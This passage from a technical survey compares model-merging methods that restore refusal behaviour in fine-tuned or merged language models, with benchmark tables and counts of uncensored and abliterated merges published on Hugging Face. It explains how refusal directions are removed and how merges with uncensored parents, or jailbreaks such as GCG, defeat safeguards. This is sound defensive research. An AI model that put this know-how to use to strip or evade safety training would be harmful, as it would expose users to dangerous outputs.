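| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 74.1 | 99.7 | 97.9 |

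MergeAlign was about as safe as the chat model and lost less than half a point on specialist tests on average. Scores on individual financial tests changed more, falling from 74.4 to 67.6 on ConvFinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, and rising from 65.6 to 74.3 on a test of sentiment in financial news. The harmful prompts were general, so the results don't show whether the medical merge would refuse a dangerous request that takes medical expertise to answer.

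The comparison with safety training overstates MergeAlign's advantage. That row shows ORPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, applied with LoRA to 7,000 examples. Training all the weights instead raised the medical model's BeaverTails score to 89.6. MergeAlign still did better, but it relied on the much larger safety effort that Meta had put into its chat model.

Reducing either vector's weight below 1 made the results worse. Weights above 1 remain untested. In two further tests, the method made a Qwen2.5 coding model safer with little loss of skill, but it made a Qwen2.5 math model worse at both safety and mathematics. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning may be more sensitive to weight changes. Randomly dropping half of the changes with DARE helped the math merge somewhat but did not fix the problem.

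### Averaging a model with its earlier self

Many specialists start from a chat model that already refuses well, and fine-tuning then weakens the refusals. For this case, *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, by Hua Farn and colleagues, proposes averaging the versions from before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

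They fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA for each of four tasks, repeating each run with three random seeds. For every merge, they tried nine values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best task score on held-out examples, without considering safety.

Each table cell gives two values, the first after fine-tuning and the second after linear merging. ASR is the percentage of harmful answers to the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI. Before fine-tuning, it was 1.2 for Llama, 0.0 for Gemma and 9.1 for Qwen. Task scores are out of 100.

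| Task | Llama-3-8B: ASR | Task score | Gemma-2-2B: ASR | Task score | Qwen2.5-7B: ASR | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.4 → 6.4 | 67.8 → 69.2 | 0.5 → 0.0 | 39.2 → 40.1 | 17.9 → 12.3 | 65.9 → 67.0 |
| Medical advice | 38.9 → 4.1 | 57.1 → 57.4 | 1.9 → 1.2 | 52.5 → 52.4 | 12.4 → 11.1 | 57.5 → 57.2 |
| Coding | 11.7 → 4.3 | 74.2 → 75.3 | 5.8 → 3.0 | 52.6 → 53.0 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 88.1 → 89.4 |
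| Tool use | 3.5 → 2.4 | 89.9 → 92.7 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 88.0 → 87.9 | 8.1 → 9.4 | 93.7 → 94.9 |

Merging lowered the ASR in ten of the twelve cases and raised the task score in nine. Llama benefited most. Qwen gained little outside the reasoning task, partly because fine-tuning had done it little harm on coding and tool use.

Llama's medical model shows the risk of choosing λ without considering safety. Linear merging cut its ASR to 4.1%, but DARE left it at 23.4% and SLERP at 24.3%. These methods differ little when a merge adds a single task vector at the same coefficient, so the gap probably comes from the λ values that happened to do best on the validation examples. The three merges' task scores were within about half a point of each other, so those scores alone gave no reason to prefer the much safer linear merge.

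Averaging also cannot restore safety that the earlier version lacked, and an equal average may keep less than half of that version's safety. Ma and colleagues used the same operation in their mathematics merges with Mistral, where a partial change caused most of the harm.

### Merging models or mixing their training data

Someone who can train models can instead combine all the training examples and train once. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares this with merging as ways to make models helpful, honest and harmless.

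They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and used ten collections of preference data, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one. The collections fell into five groups according to their goals. For merging, they trained one model on each group and merged the five models using twelve existing methods and one of their own. For mixing, they trained a single model on data from all the groups, choosing the proportions or examples by rules of thumb, a reward model's scores, or Hummer, a measure of conflict between datasets.

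Eight tests covered helpfulness, one covered honesty and two covered harmlessness. The overall gain is the average of the percentage improvements on the three goals. Higher scores are better on both Salad-Bench, which measures safe behavior on harmful requests, and OR-Bench, which measures whether a model answers harmless questions that sound harmful.

| Model | Llama: overall gain | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench | Mistral: overall gain | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench |
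|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 91.2 | 27.0 | – | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Best data mix (Hummer) | 10.2% | 92.1 | 50.1 | 1.5% | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Best existing merge method (TSVM) | 13.0% | 89.4 | 67.8 | 2.5% | 83.3 | 78.5 |
| The researchers' own method (RESM) | 15.0% | 89.9 | 69.3 | 3.4% | 84.3 | 80.3 |

TSVM and RESM both break each task vector into its main directions and reduce the overlap between the parents' vectors before adding them. TSVM is the fairer comparison because Yang and colleagues designed RESM. TSVM leads the best mix by about three percentage points on Llama and one on Mistral.

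They conclude that merging is better than mixing, but their tables support that only for some methods. On each of the two starting models, three of the twelve existing methods beat the best mix, and only TSVM did so on both. Plain TIES gained 0.5% on Llama. The Llama model trained only on the group for helpfulness and harmlessness gained 9.7%, beating eight of the twelve merges that included it.

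On Llama, TSVM's entire gain in "harmlessness" came from OR-Bench, because the merged model refused fewer harmless questions. Its score on Salad-Bench, which tests responses to harmful requests, was lower than the starting model's. Refusing fewer harmless questions is useful, but the data mix was slightly better at avoiding harmful answers. On Mistral, TSVM improved both scores more than the data mix did.

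### What a hobbyist would need

A hobbyist who downloads finished models usually has no record of their training data and may have only one graphics processor.

| Method | Models required | Safety data | Search or repeated testing | Could a hobbyist do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | The original chat model and an unaligned copy | About 100 harmful questions with answers | Optional | Yes, with some training or a suitable published copy |
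| EvoMM with refusals | At least one safe parent, an uncensored model and a classifier | Generated automatically | Many merges over about 100 rounds | Yes, given enough computing time |
| LM-Cocktail with refusals | The same | Generated automatically | One pass over each parent | Yes |
| MergeAlign | A specialist and a safe chat model from the same pre-trained model | None | None | Yes, if the lineage is known |
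| Before-and-after averaging | A fine-tune and the safe model it started from | None | Nine values of λ, scored on the task | Yes, if the lineage is known |
| Merging preference-trained models | Several models trained from one chat model | Preference data for training them | Depends on the merge method | Only if someone has published suitable models |

MergeAlign needs the least compute. Thakkar and colleagues ran it in three to four minutes on one GPU, and it can also run on a CPU. A published abliterated model might replace the unaligned copy in RESTA, although Bhardwaj and colleagues did not try this.

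The lineage requirement is easy to get wrong. Suppose a specialist descends from the chat model, and its change from there is *s*. Measured from the pre-trained model, its task vector is τ_align + *s*, so MergeAlign would produce

$$\theta_{\text{pre}}+2\,\tau_{\text{align}}+s$$

Using MergeAlign on a specialist fine-tuned from an instruction-tuned model applies the instruction tuning twice, and *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* found that merge coefficients above 1 ruined performance. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning is better for such a specialist, while MergeAlign suits one trained from the pre-trained model. To choose between the methods, a hobbyist needs a model card that correctly states whether the specialist was trained from the pre-trained or the instruction-tuned version of the base model.

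If no safe parent exists, someone has to train one. *SafeMERGE*, whose method works layer by layer, used a safe model trained on a small amount of public safety data and could reuse it across several fine-tuning tasks. Training such a model is modest work for a research group, but many people merge models to avoid training.

Hobbyists' merges may also be harder to repair than the ones in these experiments. The specialist models here refused weakly as a side effect of their training, and none of the five research groups tested its method on a merge with a deliberately uncensored parent. Hammoud and colleagues evaluated their repairs with only a static test and on merges of at most three parents, while the published merge they used as a warning had seven.

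## Methods that protect particular layers, parameters or directions

Most of the repairs so far scale a parent or a safety vector by the same amount throughout the model. If only part of a weight change damages refusal, a merge could adjust that part and leave the rest of the skill intact. SafeMERGE tries this with whole layers, LED-Merging with single weights, and AlignMerge and SubSafe-Merge with directions, which can involve many weights.

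### SafeMERGE: blending in safe layers

SafeMERGE is for someone who has fine-tuned a chat model with LoRA on a harmless task and wants the lost refusals back. The method in *SafeMERGE* requires a fourth model besides the pre-trained model, the chat model and the fine-tune. This "safe model" is the chat model after further training on harmful requests with safe answers. For each layer, the algorithm has three steps:

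1. Subtract the pre-trained weights from the chat model's weights. The difference *V* stands for the safety direction, although it contains everything else that instruction tuning changed.
2. Multiply the fine-tune's weight change, Δ*W*<sub>f</sub>, by *C* = *VV*ᵀ/‖*V*‖ and measure the cosine similarity between the result and the original change:

$$\rho=\cos(\Delta W_f,\;C\,\Delta W_f)$$

3. If ρ is at least a threshold τ, keep the fine-tuned layer. If it is lower, blend in the safe model's change, Δ*W*<sub>s</sub>:

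$$\Delta W_{\text{merge}}=\alpha\,\Delta W_f+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s$$

Suppose instruction tuning changed a layer three times as much along one direction as along another, so that *VV*ᵀ multiplies an update's components along those directions by 9 and 1, respectively. The results for three possible updates with τ = 0.7 are as follows.

| Fine-tune's change | After multiplying by *VV*ᵀ | ρ | Decision |
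|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (9, 1) | 0.78 | Keep |
| (1, 3) | (9, 3) | 0.60 | Blend in the safe layer |
| (−1, −1) | (−9, −1) | 0.78 | Keep |

The last row shows a weakness in the criterion. Reversing an update reverses both sides of the comparison and leaves ρ unchanged, so an update that exactly undid the strongest part of instruction tuning would score close to 1, and the method would keep it. *SafeMERGE* nevertheless describes the criterion as catching updates that are orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction.

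The researchers fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen chat models on GSM8K and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. They used thresholds of about 0.65 to 0.75 and kept 70–80% of the fine-tune's change in the layers they blended. They blended 28 or 29 of the 64 layers in the Llama models and 34 of the 56 in the Qwen models, counting each weight matrix that LoRA altered as one layer.

Each cell below gives the score before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and after SafeMERGE. Harmfulness is the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3 flagged on DirectHarm, a set of plainly worded harmful requests.

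| Chat model | GSM8K accuracy | Harmfulness | PubMedQA accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7 → 27.4 → 27.0 | 5.0 → 27.8 → 7.5 | 55.2 → 72.6 → 72.2 | 5.0 → 12.5 → 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 → 78.2 → 78.5 | 11.3 → 28.3 → 8.8 | 74.4 → 78.8 → 79.0 | 11.3 → 23.5 → 9.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 58.4 → 70.1 → 72.9 | 18.2 → 25.3 → 8.2 | 73.6 → 79.6 → 80.3 | 18.2 → 26.0 → 8.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6 → 77.0 → 78.4 | 14.2 → 22.1 → 10.1 | 73.2 → 78.8 → 79.5 | 14.2 → 20.2 → 11.1 |

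SafeMERGE kept nearly all of the skill in every case, and in six of the eight it left the model safer than the original chat model. This gain presumably comes from the extra safety training. The safe version of Llama-3.1 had a harmfulness of 6.3%, compared with 11.3% for the chat model. More safety data did not always help, since Qwen-2's harmfulness was 6.8% after 500 safety examples and 9.2% after 2,500. The researchers kept the safest of four versions for each chat model, judging them on the same harmful requests used in the results, so the scores may be slightly too favorable.

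A comparison with SafeLoRA, an earlier method, also suggests that much of the gain comes from the safe model. SafeLoRA applies a similar layer test but projects the flagged changes onto the safety direction and does not use a safe model. On Llama-3.1 fine-tuned for GSM8K, harmfulness was 15.1% with SafeLoRA and 8.8% with SafeMERGE. Mixing 2,500 safety examples into the original fine-tuning data resulted in 12.5%.

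The test for choosing which layers to blend has weaker support. It relies on the difference between chat and pre-trained models, which did not separate harmful changes from useful ones in the tests by Ponkshe and colleagues. Blending a safe model into half of the layers might work whichever layers are chosen. The SafeMERGE paper checks its criterion by replacing cosine similarity with Euclidean distance, which measures how far a layer has moved. On Llama-3.1, harmfulness rose to 17.4% and GSM8K accuracy fell to 42.1%. That accuracy is far below the fine-tune's 78.2% and the untouched chat model's 73.8%, which suggests that the distance-based merge damaged the model and makes it a poor baseline. A merge that blended the same number of randomly chosen layers would be a better baseline.

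The blending rule also mattered. DARE did about as well as linear blending, but TIES failed in seven of the eight cases. With Qwen-2.5, TIES gave a GSM8K accuracy of 56.7% and a harmfulness of 15.5%, close to the chat model before fine-tuning, so it had removed the math gain from fine-tuning as well as the increase in harmfulness.

### LED-Merging: separating the weights that each parent needs

SafeMERGE repairs one fine-tuned model at a time. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) handles merges of several finished models and works weight by weight. (This is a different group from the Ma and colleagues behind SkillSafe-Bench.) The paper attributes the loss of safety to two causes: methods such as TIES judge a change by its size, which is a poor guide to whether it matters for safety, and different parent models change the same important weights in conflicting ways.

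The method's name stands for its three steps: location, election and disjoint merging.

**Location** scores every weight in each parent and in the reference model, which here is the pre-trained model. For each parent, it uses a set of questions with answers from that parent's specialty. The score of a weight is

$$I(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\bigr|$$

where ∇<sub>θ</sub>ℒ is the gradient, or how fast the error on the answers changes as the weight changes. The product estimates how much the error would change if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1.

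**Election** keeps only the weights that score in the same top fraction in both the parent and the reference model.

**Disjoint merging** drops any weight that more than one parent has elected. The merge then adds each parent's changes at the weights that remain:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}}=\theta_{\text{ref}}+\sum_i\lambda_i\,m_i\odot\tau_i$$

The mask *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a weight that only parent *i* elected and 0 otherwise. If the chat model elects weights 1, 2 and 3 and the mathematics model elects 3 and 4, the merge takes the chat model's changes to weights 1 and 2 and the mathematics model's change to weight 4. Weight 3 returns to its pre-trained value because both parents elected it, which the method treats as a conflict. The formula printed in the paper would drop nothing when there are only two parents, but the paper's two-parent results make sense only if weights elected by both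 are dropped.

Ma, Liu and colleagues tested the method on three model families. The table compares it with TIES, and for Llama-3 also with Model Stock, an averaging method. ASR is the percentage measured on plain HarmBench requests. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks.

| Family | Model | ASR | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Chat parent | 21.5 | 81.1 | 1.0 |
| | Mathematics parent | 42.0 | 79.0 | – |
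| | Coding parent | 61.3 | – | 33.6 |
| | TIES merge of all three | 41.3 | 53.0 | 50.2 |
| | Model Stock merge | 23.3 | 52.9 | 47.8 |
| | LED merge | 20.8 | 52.4 | 44.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Chat parent | 54.8 | 50.2 | – |
| | Mathematics parent | 46.0 | 75.4 | – |
| | TIES merge | 62.0 | 59.2 | – |
| | LED merge | 16.0 | 50.3 | – |
| Llama-2-13B | Chat parent | 28.3 | 52.2 | 31.4 |
| | Mathematics parent | 45.8 | 64.2 | – |
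| | Coding parent | 15.5 | – | 22.8 |
| | TIES merge of all three | 38.3 | 62.9 | 31.4 |
| | LED merge | 4.0 | 46.4 | 23.8 |

The LED merges had the lowest ASR in every family, but none beat its chat parent on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. The Mistral merge matched its parent, and the other two scored lower than theirs. The abstract claims that the method preserves 95% of utility and cites the Llama-3 merge's 52.4% on GSM8K, but that is only 66% of the mathematics parent's score, as the body of the paper acknowledges. Llama-3's chat parent would be a better choice for someone who wanted a safe model for mathematics, since it had almost the same ASR and scored 81.1%. Coding on Llama-3 is the exception, with the LED merge scoring higher than the coding parent. Model Stock scored slightly higher still, and its ASR was only 2.5 points above the LED merge's.

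In an experiment on Mistral, the loss in mathematics came from the disjoint step, which lowered the merge's GSM8K score from 72.9% to 50.3% and its ASR from 63.0% to 16.0%. Ma, Liu and colleagues also found that the weights most important for safety and those most important for skills overlap substantially, especially in the attention layers. This is hard to reconcile with Wei and colleagues' finding that the two sets are largely separate. If the overlap is large, removing shared weights must discard much of what each parent learned.

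It is less clear why the Mistral merge had an ASR of only 16% when both of its parents had ASRs of at least 46%. The researchers credit their method of selecting weights. The merge may also refuse too readily or give evasive answers that the judge does not count as harmful. The safety tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, cannot rule this out because they contain only requests a model should refuse.

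The results depend heavily on how the weights are elected. Electing them by their importance in the parent alone gave an ASR of 58.0%, and by their importance in the reference model alone, 35.3%. When the researchers picked weights at random or scored them with Wanda, a measure designed for pruning networks, the merged model could no longer follow instructions properly. They used a grid search to find the best share of weights to elect. Taking only the top 10% from the chat parent lowered the ASR to 7.8% but also lowered the GSM8K score to 42.4%. The researchers warn that an adaptive attack could target the weights that the disjoint step separates, but they did not test one.

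### AlignMerge: making moves in sensitive directions costly

If safety depends on combinations of weights, keeping or dropping individual weights protects it only crudely. AlignMerge, which Roy and colleagues built around their measure of alignment drift, discourages changes along such combinations but doesn't forbid them.

The method finds them with Fisher information, the measure of sensitivity that alignment drift also relies on:

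$$F=\mathbb{E}\bigl[g\,g^{\top}\bigr],\qquad g=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *g* is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the weights. A small weight change δ shifts the model's output probabilities by about ½δᵀ*F*δ. Roy and colleagues estimate *F* at the instruction-tuned reference model, once on ordinary tasks (*G*) and once on safety prompts (*F*<sub>A</sub>). The strongest directions of *F*<sub>A</sub> form the alignment subspace, and *P*<sub>A</sub> projects a weight change onto it.

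AlignMerge then looks for the change δ from the reference model that minimizes

$$\sum_k w_k\lVert\delta-\tau_k\rVert_G^2+\beta_1\lVert P_A\delta\rVert_{F_A}^2+\beta_2\bigl[\max\{0,\;A_{\min}-A(\theta_{\text{ref}}+\delta)\}\bigr]^2$$

where ‖*x*‖²<sub>G</sub> means *x*ᵀ*Gx*, and likewise for *F*<sub>A</sub>. The first term keeps the merge close to its parents, the second charges for movement in the alignment subspace, and the third applies only if an overall alignment score *A* falls below a minimum. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much the two safety terms count.

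Minimizing the first term alone gives the weighted average of the task vectors, because *G* cancels out of the solution. The term therefore adds no protection beyond giving better-aligned parents larger weights *w*<sub>k</sub> in that average. Any other protection has to come from the other two terms.

To see the second term at work, take a single parent whose task vector is (1, 1), and suppose that only the first direction matters for safety. With *G* equal to 9 and 1 along the two directions and *F*<sub>A</sub> equal to 4 and 0, as in the paper's illustrations, the best change is

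$$\delta=\left(\frac{9}{9+4\beta_1},\;1\right)$$

The merge keeps 69% of the parent's change along the sensitive direction at β₁ = 1 and 20% at β₁ = 9. The penalty does not affect the change along the other direction. Because the penalty does not depend on the sign of a change, it also shrinks a parent's change that would make the model safer.

The third term uses the Alignment Quality Index (AQI), which measures how cleanly the model's internal activity separates safe from unsafe behavior. If the reference model scores 0.90 and the user requires 95% of that, the minimum is 0.855. A merge that scores 0.87 gets no penalty, while one that scores 0.84 falls short by 0.015 and gets a penalty of β₂ times 0.015², or 0.000225β₂.

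For each of five model families, Roy and colleagues merged an instruction-tuned model, a version with extra safety training, and one or more specialist models. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. The judge is a language model that rates how well aligned the answers are.

| Model | AQI | Toxic answers (%) | Judge's rating | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.62 | 18.4 | 7.4 | 73.5 |
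| Safety-trained model | 0.78 | 6.1 | 8.3 | 69.2 |
| Expert 1 | 0.55 | 25.8 | 6.9 | 79.1 |
| Expert 2 | 0.57 | 24.1 | 7.1 | 80.3 |
| Plain average | 0.59 | 22.7 | 7.0 | 78.4 |
| TIES | 0.67 | 17.6 | 7.6 | 78.2 |
| SafeMERGE | 0.72 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 77.4 |
| MergeAlign | 0.73 | 10.5 | 8.0 | 78.0 |
| AlignMerge | 0.77 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 79.6 |
| AlignMerge without the subspace penalty | 0.70 | 14.7 | 7.7 | 79.1 |
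| AlignMerge without the minimum score | 0.71 | 13.9 | 7.8 | 79.0 |

On these figures, AlignMerge is nearly as safe as the safety-trained model and reasons nearly as well as the better expert. Removing either safety term loses much of the gain. Averaged over the other four families, 8.9% of its answers were toxic, compared with 23.4% for plain averaging. AQI is a doubtful measure because AlignMerge optimizes it directly, but toxicity and the judge's rating also favor AlignMerge.

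The comparison with rival methods is hard to interpret. The paper attributes MergeAlign to Hammoud and colleagues and says it tunes coefficients on synthetic safety data. That description fits Hammoud and colleagues' own method, which searches using refusals. MergeAlign is by Thakkar and colleagues and adds two task vectors. The paper also describes SafeMERGE as comparing the fine-tune's change with the safe model's and choosing one of them, which differs from the published algorithm. The baselines may therefore not be the methods they are named after. The results also list a distance of zero between the instruction-tuned model and the experts. Under the paper's formula, this is possible only if they are the same model.

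The full Fisher matrix is too large to compute, since for a model with 8 billion weights it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Roy and colleagues often use approximations that keep only its diagonal or blocks along it, and they have not measured how much this weakens the protection. With a purely diagonal matrix, every direction is a single weight, and the advantage over weight-by-weight methods largely disappears. Roy and colleagues also say that the subspace will miss any kind of harm absent from the prompts used to estimate it. Their safety tests included a fixed collection of jailbreaks but no attack that adapts to the model.

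### SubSafe-Merge: deleting the change along refusal directions

AlignMerge shrinks a change in the sensitive directions, and SubSafe-Merge removes it entirely. Ma and colleagues start from the safety subspace that they built by subtracting an abliterated copy from the reference model, and project each task vector off it before merging:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}}=\theta_{\text{ref}}+\sum_i\lambda_i\,(I-UU^{\top})\,f(\tau_i)$$

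As before, *UU*ᵀ gives the part of a change inside the subspace, and *I* leaves a vector unchanged. In the earlier example with the safety direction (0.8, 0.6), the part of the change (5, 0) inside the subspace was (3.2, 2.4). SubSafe-Merge would keep the remainder, (1.8, −2.4). The calculation requires no harmful requests, training or gradients.

Each cell with an arrow compares a plain task-arithmetic merge at λ = 0.6 with the same merge after projection. The columns headed "alone" give the reference model's own ASR.

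| Reference model | Added parent (overlap with the subspace) | Static ASR alone | Static ASR, merged | GCG ASR alone | GCG ASR, merged | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Abliterated, same recipe (0.99) | 0.20 | 0.46 → 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.54 → 0.36 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Abliterated, same recipe (0.99) | 0.17 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.34 → 0.16 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B | Abliterated, same recipe (0.99) | 0.48 | 0.59 → 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.68 → 0.66 | 0.49 → 0.49 |
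| Qwen2.5-7B | Josiefied abliterated-v2 (0.32) | 0.20 | 0.62 → 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 → 0.54 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Orion, further training (0.001) | 0.20 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.79 → 0.79 |

The apparently complete repair in the first two rows, with no loss of skill, came from an easy test. The parent's change lies 99% inside the subspace, so projecting out that subspace removes nearly everything the parent contributed and leaves almost the reference model. Leaving out the parent would have done the same. The abliterated parent had no extra skill to lose, so capability did not fall. A harder test would use a parent that combines a valuable skill with the same kind of abliteration, which is the case where the method would be useful.

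The GCG results that are lower than the reference models' rates aren't evidence of added robustness either. Qwen's drop from 0.48 to 0.36 amounts to six requests out of 50, and Ma and colleagues warn against overinterpreting such differences.

Projection was less effective in the other rows. Orion's change lies almost entirely outside the subspace, so projection left the merge about as unsafe as before. For Josiefied v2, which was made with a different abliteration recipe, projection undid about half of the rise in static ASR but did not help under attack. On Mistral, it returned static ASR to its starting point, which was already 0.48, and barely changed ASR under GCG.

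The exact number of directions seems unimportant, since removing one direction repaired Qwen's merge with the same-recipe parent as well as removing eight.

### SafeMERGE and SubSafe-Merge head to head

Ma and colleagues compared their method with an adapted version of SafeMERGE on Qwen and the same-recipe abliterated parent.

| Model | Static ASR | GCG ASR | Template ASR | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
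| Qwen alone | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Plain merge | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| SubSafe-Merge | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Adapted SafeMERGE | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

SubSafe-Merge and SafeMERGE had nearly the same results except under GCG, where 12 requests succeeded only against SubSafe-Merge and six only against SafeMERGE. Chance could easily produce that split (p = 0.24). Under the template attack, both merges were as vulnerable as Qwen itself.

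The adapted version reset the same 57 of the model's 339 layers to the reference weights at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The abliteration edit was evidently in those layers, so resetting them removed the same change that SubSafe-Merge removed by projection. Ma and colleagues expect the methods to differ for parent models whose overlap is concentrated in a few layers.

The result is weak evidence about SafeMERGE as published. The original blends in layers from a safe model, which the adapted version does not have. The adapted version also reverses the test for choosing layers, intervening when a change has high overlap with a subspace built from abliteration, rather than low similarity to the original's subspace. With the abliteration subspace, the original rule would give the abliterated layers a similarity close to 1 and leave them in place.

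The reversal comes from different interpretations of a safety direction. SafeMERGE treats departure from the direction of instruction tuning as a sign of damage, while AlignMerge and SubSafe-Merge treat movement within their subspaces as the danger. The first interpretation can suit ordinary fine-tuning, which may damage refusal in many ways, and the second can suit abliteration, which makes one specific edit.

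### Requirements and testing

| Method | Data needed | Safe model needed | Parents in the tests | Tested under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMERGE | 100–2,500 safety examples to train the safe model | Yes, besides the chat and pre-trained models | Benign LoRA fine-tunes only | No; the adapted version under GCG and templates |
| LED-Merging | Questions with answers for each parent's specialty, including safety | Yes, as one of the parents | Chat, mathematics and coding models, none chosen as uncensored | No |
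| AlignMerge | Task examples and labeled safe and unsafe behavior | Yes, a safety-trained model besides the reference model | Task experts | Fixed jailbreaks only |
| SubSafe-Merge | None | The safety-trained reference model and an abliterated copy of it | Uncensored models and one general-instruction fine-tune | Yes, including GCG, templates and Crescendo |

Only SubSafe-Merge was tested on parent models whose makers had deliberately removed refusal, and it worked fully only when a model made with the same recipe was already available. LED-Merging's Llama-3 coding parent was the closest to these among the other methods' parents, giving harmful answers to 61% of HarmBench requests and 90% of SORRY-Bench requests. SafeMERGE has the most consistent results for its intended use, repairing a benign fine-tune whose starting model is known.

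The SafeMERGE researchers publish their code in their own GitHub repository, and Ma and colleagues release their merging and testing code with SkillSafe-Bench. It is unclear whether MergeKit or any other common merging program includes any of the four methods. SafeMERGE's blending step and SubSafe-Merge would be fairly easy to add to MergeKit, because both can process one block of weights at a time. LED-Merging and AlignMerge require gradients, so a user would have to run the models on example data, which takes much more memory than combining their weights on a laptop.

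## What counts of published models show about merges and their parents

Researchers built most of the merges described so far from parents whose history they knew. On Hugging Face, people can publish a merge without saying what went into it, so merges are hard to count, and the ones with an uncensored parent are even harder to find.

### How many merges are public

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and traced which models came from which. They found that merges were considerably rarer than the other kinds of derivative: fine-tunes, adapters (small sets of extra weights loaded on top of a model) and quantized copies (versions with less precise weights that need less memory).

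*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,556,240 model records retrieved on February 3, 2026, and builds a family network from those that named a parent. Of the network's 685,139 models, 14,455 (about 2%) are merges, 243,502 are fine-tunes, 270,177 are adapters and 124,908 are quantized copies. These categories and the original base models add up to slightly more than the whole network, so some models are probably counted in two categories.

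Merges make up a similar share in a separate count of small models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) lists the derivatives of seven popular base models with 1 to 2 billion weights, as Hugging Face recorded them in January 2026. Of the 3,591 derivatives, 54 (1.5%) are merges.

The figure of 14,455 could be too high or too low. It includes some models that are not merges in the sense used here. For example, Wei and colleagues give Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B as an example of a merge, but its listed parents include an image-processing model and a Qwen language model. These two kinds of network have no matching weights to average, so the developers must have joined them as components. The count also leaves out every merge whose publisher did not name the parents.

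Merges are a small share of published models, but they are used disproportionately often. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that merged language models often become more popular than their parents. On average, they also had 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, as measured by downloads of each model's descendants.

### How many have uncensored parents

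Two studies have counted merges among uncensored models. The more recent, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms associated with removing refusals, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything published by 15 prolific makers of uncensored models. They found 17,727 candidate repositories (a repository is the page and files of one published model or dataset).

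OpenAI's GPT-5 then rejected 30% of the candidates as irrelevant and sorted the remaining 12,360 into 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 harmful datasets. Merges make up 4.4% of this total, but most of the total is compressed copies. Among the 4,018 repositories that GPT-5 labeled as either an original or a merge, 13.6% are merges.

Nobody checked GPT-5's labels against human ones, and 10a Labs did not measure how many uncensored models the search missed. It could have missed many merges, because it finds a merge only if the publisher used a word such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" or was one of the 15 makers. Suppose someone merges an abliterated model with a mathematics model and calls the result Atlas-Math-7B. The search may find it if the card names the abliterated parent. If someone else then merges Atlas-Math-7B with a third model, the new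 card will probably name Atlas-Math-7B but not its abliterated parent, and so will lack the keyword.

#### Tracing uncensored models through their relatives

The other study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), examined uncensored models as tools for cybercrime. It tried to get around missing keywords by looking at a model's relatives. The researchers collected 17,104 language models and 1,309 training datasets from Hugging Face and linked them in a graph. Arrows run from each model to its fine-tunes, merges, compressed copies and other derivatives, and from each dataset to the models trained on it.

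A neural network then labeled every model as censored or uncensored. It combined a numerical summary of each model's card and configuration with the summaries of the model's neighbors in the graph, weighting some neighbors more heavily than others. The card for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B doesn't state whether the model refuses harmful requests, but it names the training dataset, toxic-dpo-v0.1, which contains harmful material. The network labeled the model uncensored based on this link. In a later test, the model answered 93% of harmful prompts without refusing.

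The researchers trained and checked the network on 2,436 models with known labels, half of them uncensored. It labeled 98.9% correctly, compared with 74.2% for keyword matching. But these models were easier to classify than average, because the uncensored ones came from a public list or carried an "uncensored" tag, and the censored ones came from established organizations whose cards described safety training. A hobbyist's merge with a three-line card gives the method much less information.

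The network identified 11,598 uncensored models, of which 744 (6.4%) were merges. Two researchers identified the merges by reading the models' cards, tags and configuration files. SLERP was the most common merge method, followed by DARE-TIES, and 538 of the merges were made with MergeKit. One of them, SwallowMaid-8B-L3-SPPO-abliterated, combined six models, two of them uncensored, over three successive merges.

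| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | March 2026 | July 2025 |
| Main way of finding candidates | Keyword search | Keyword search |
| Way of labeling them | GPT-5 | Graph of related models and datasets |
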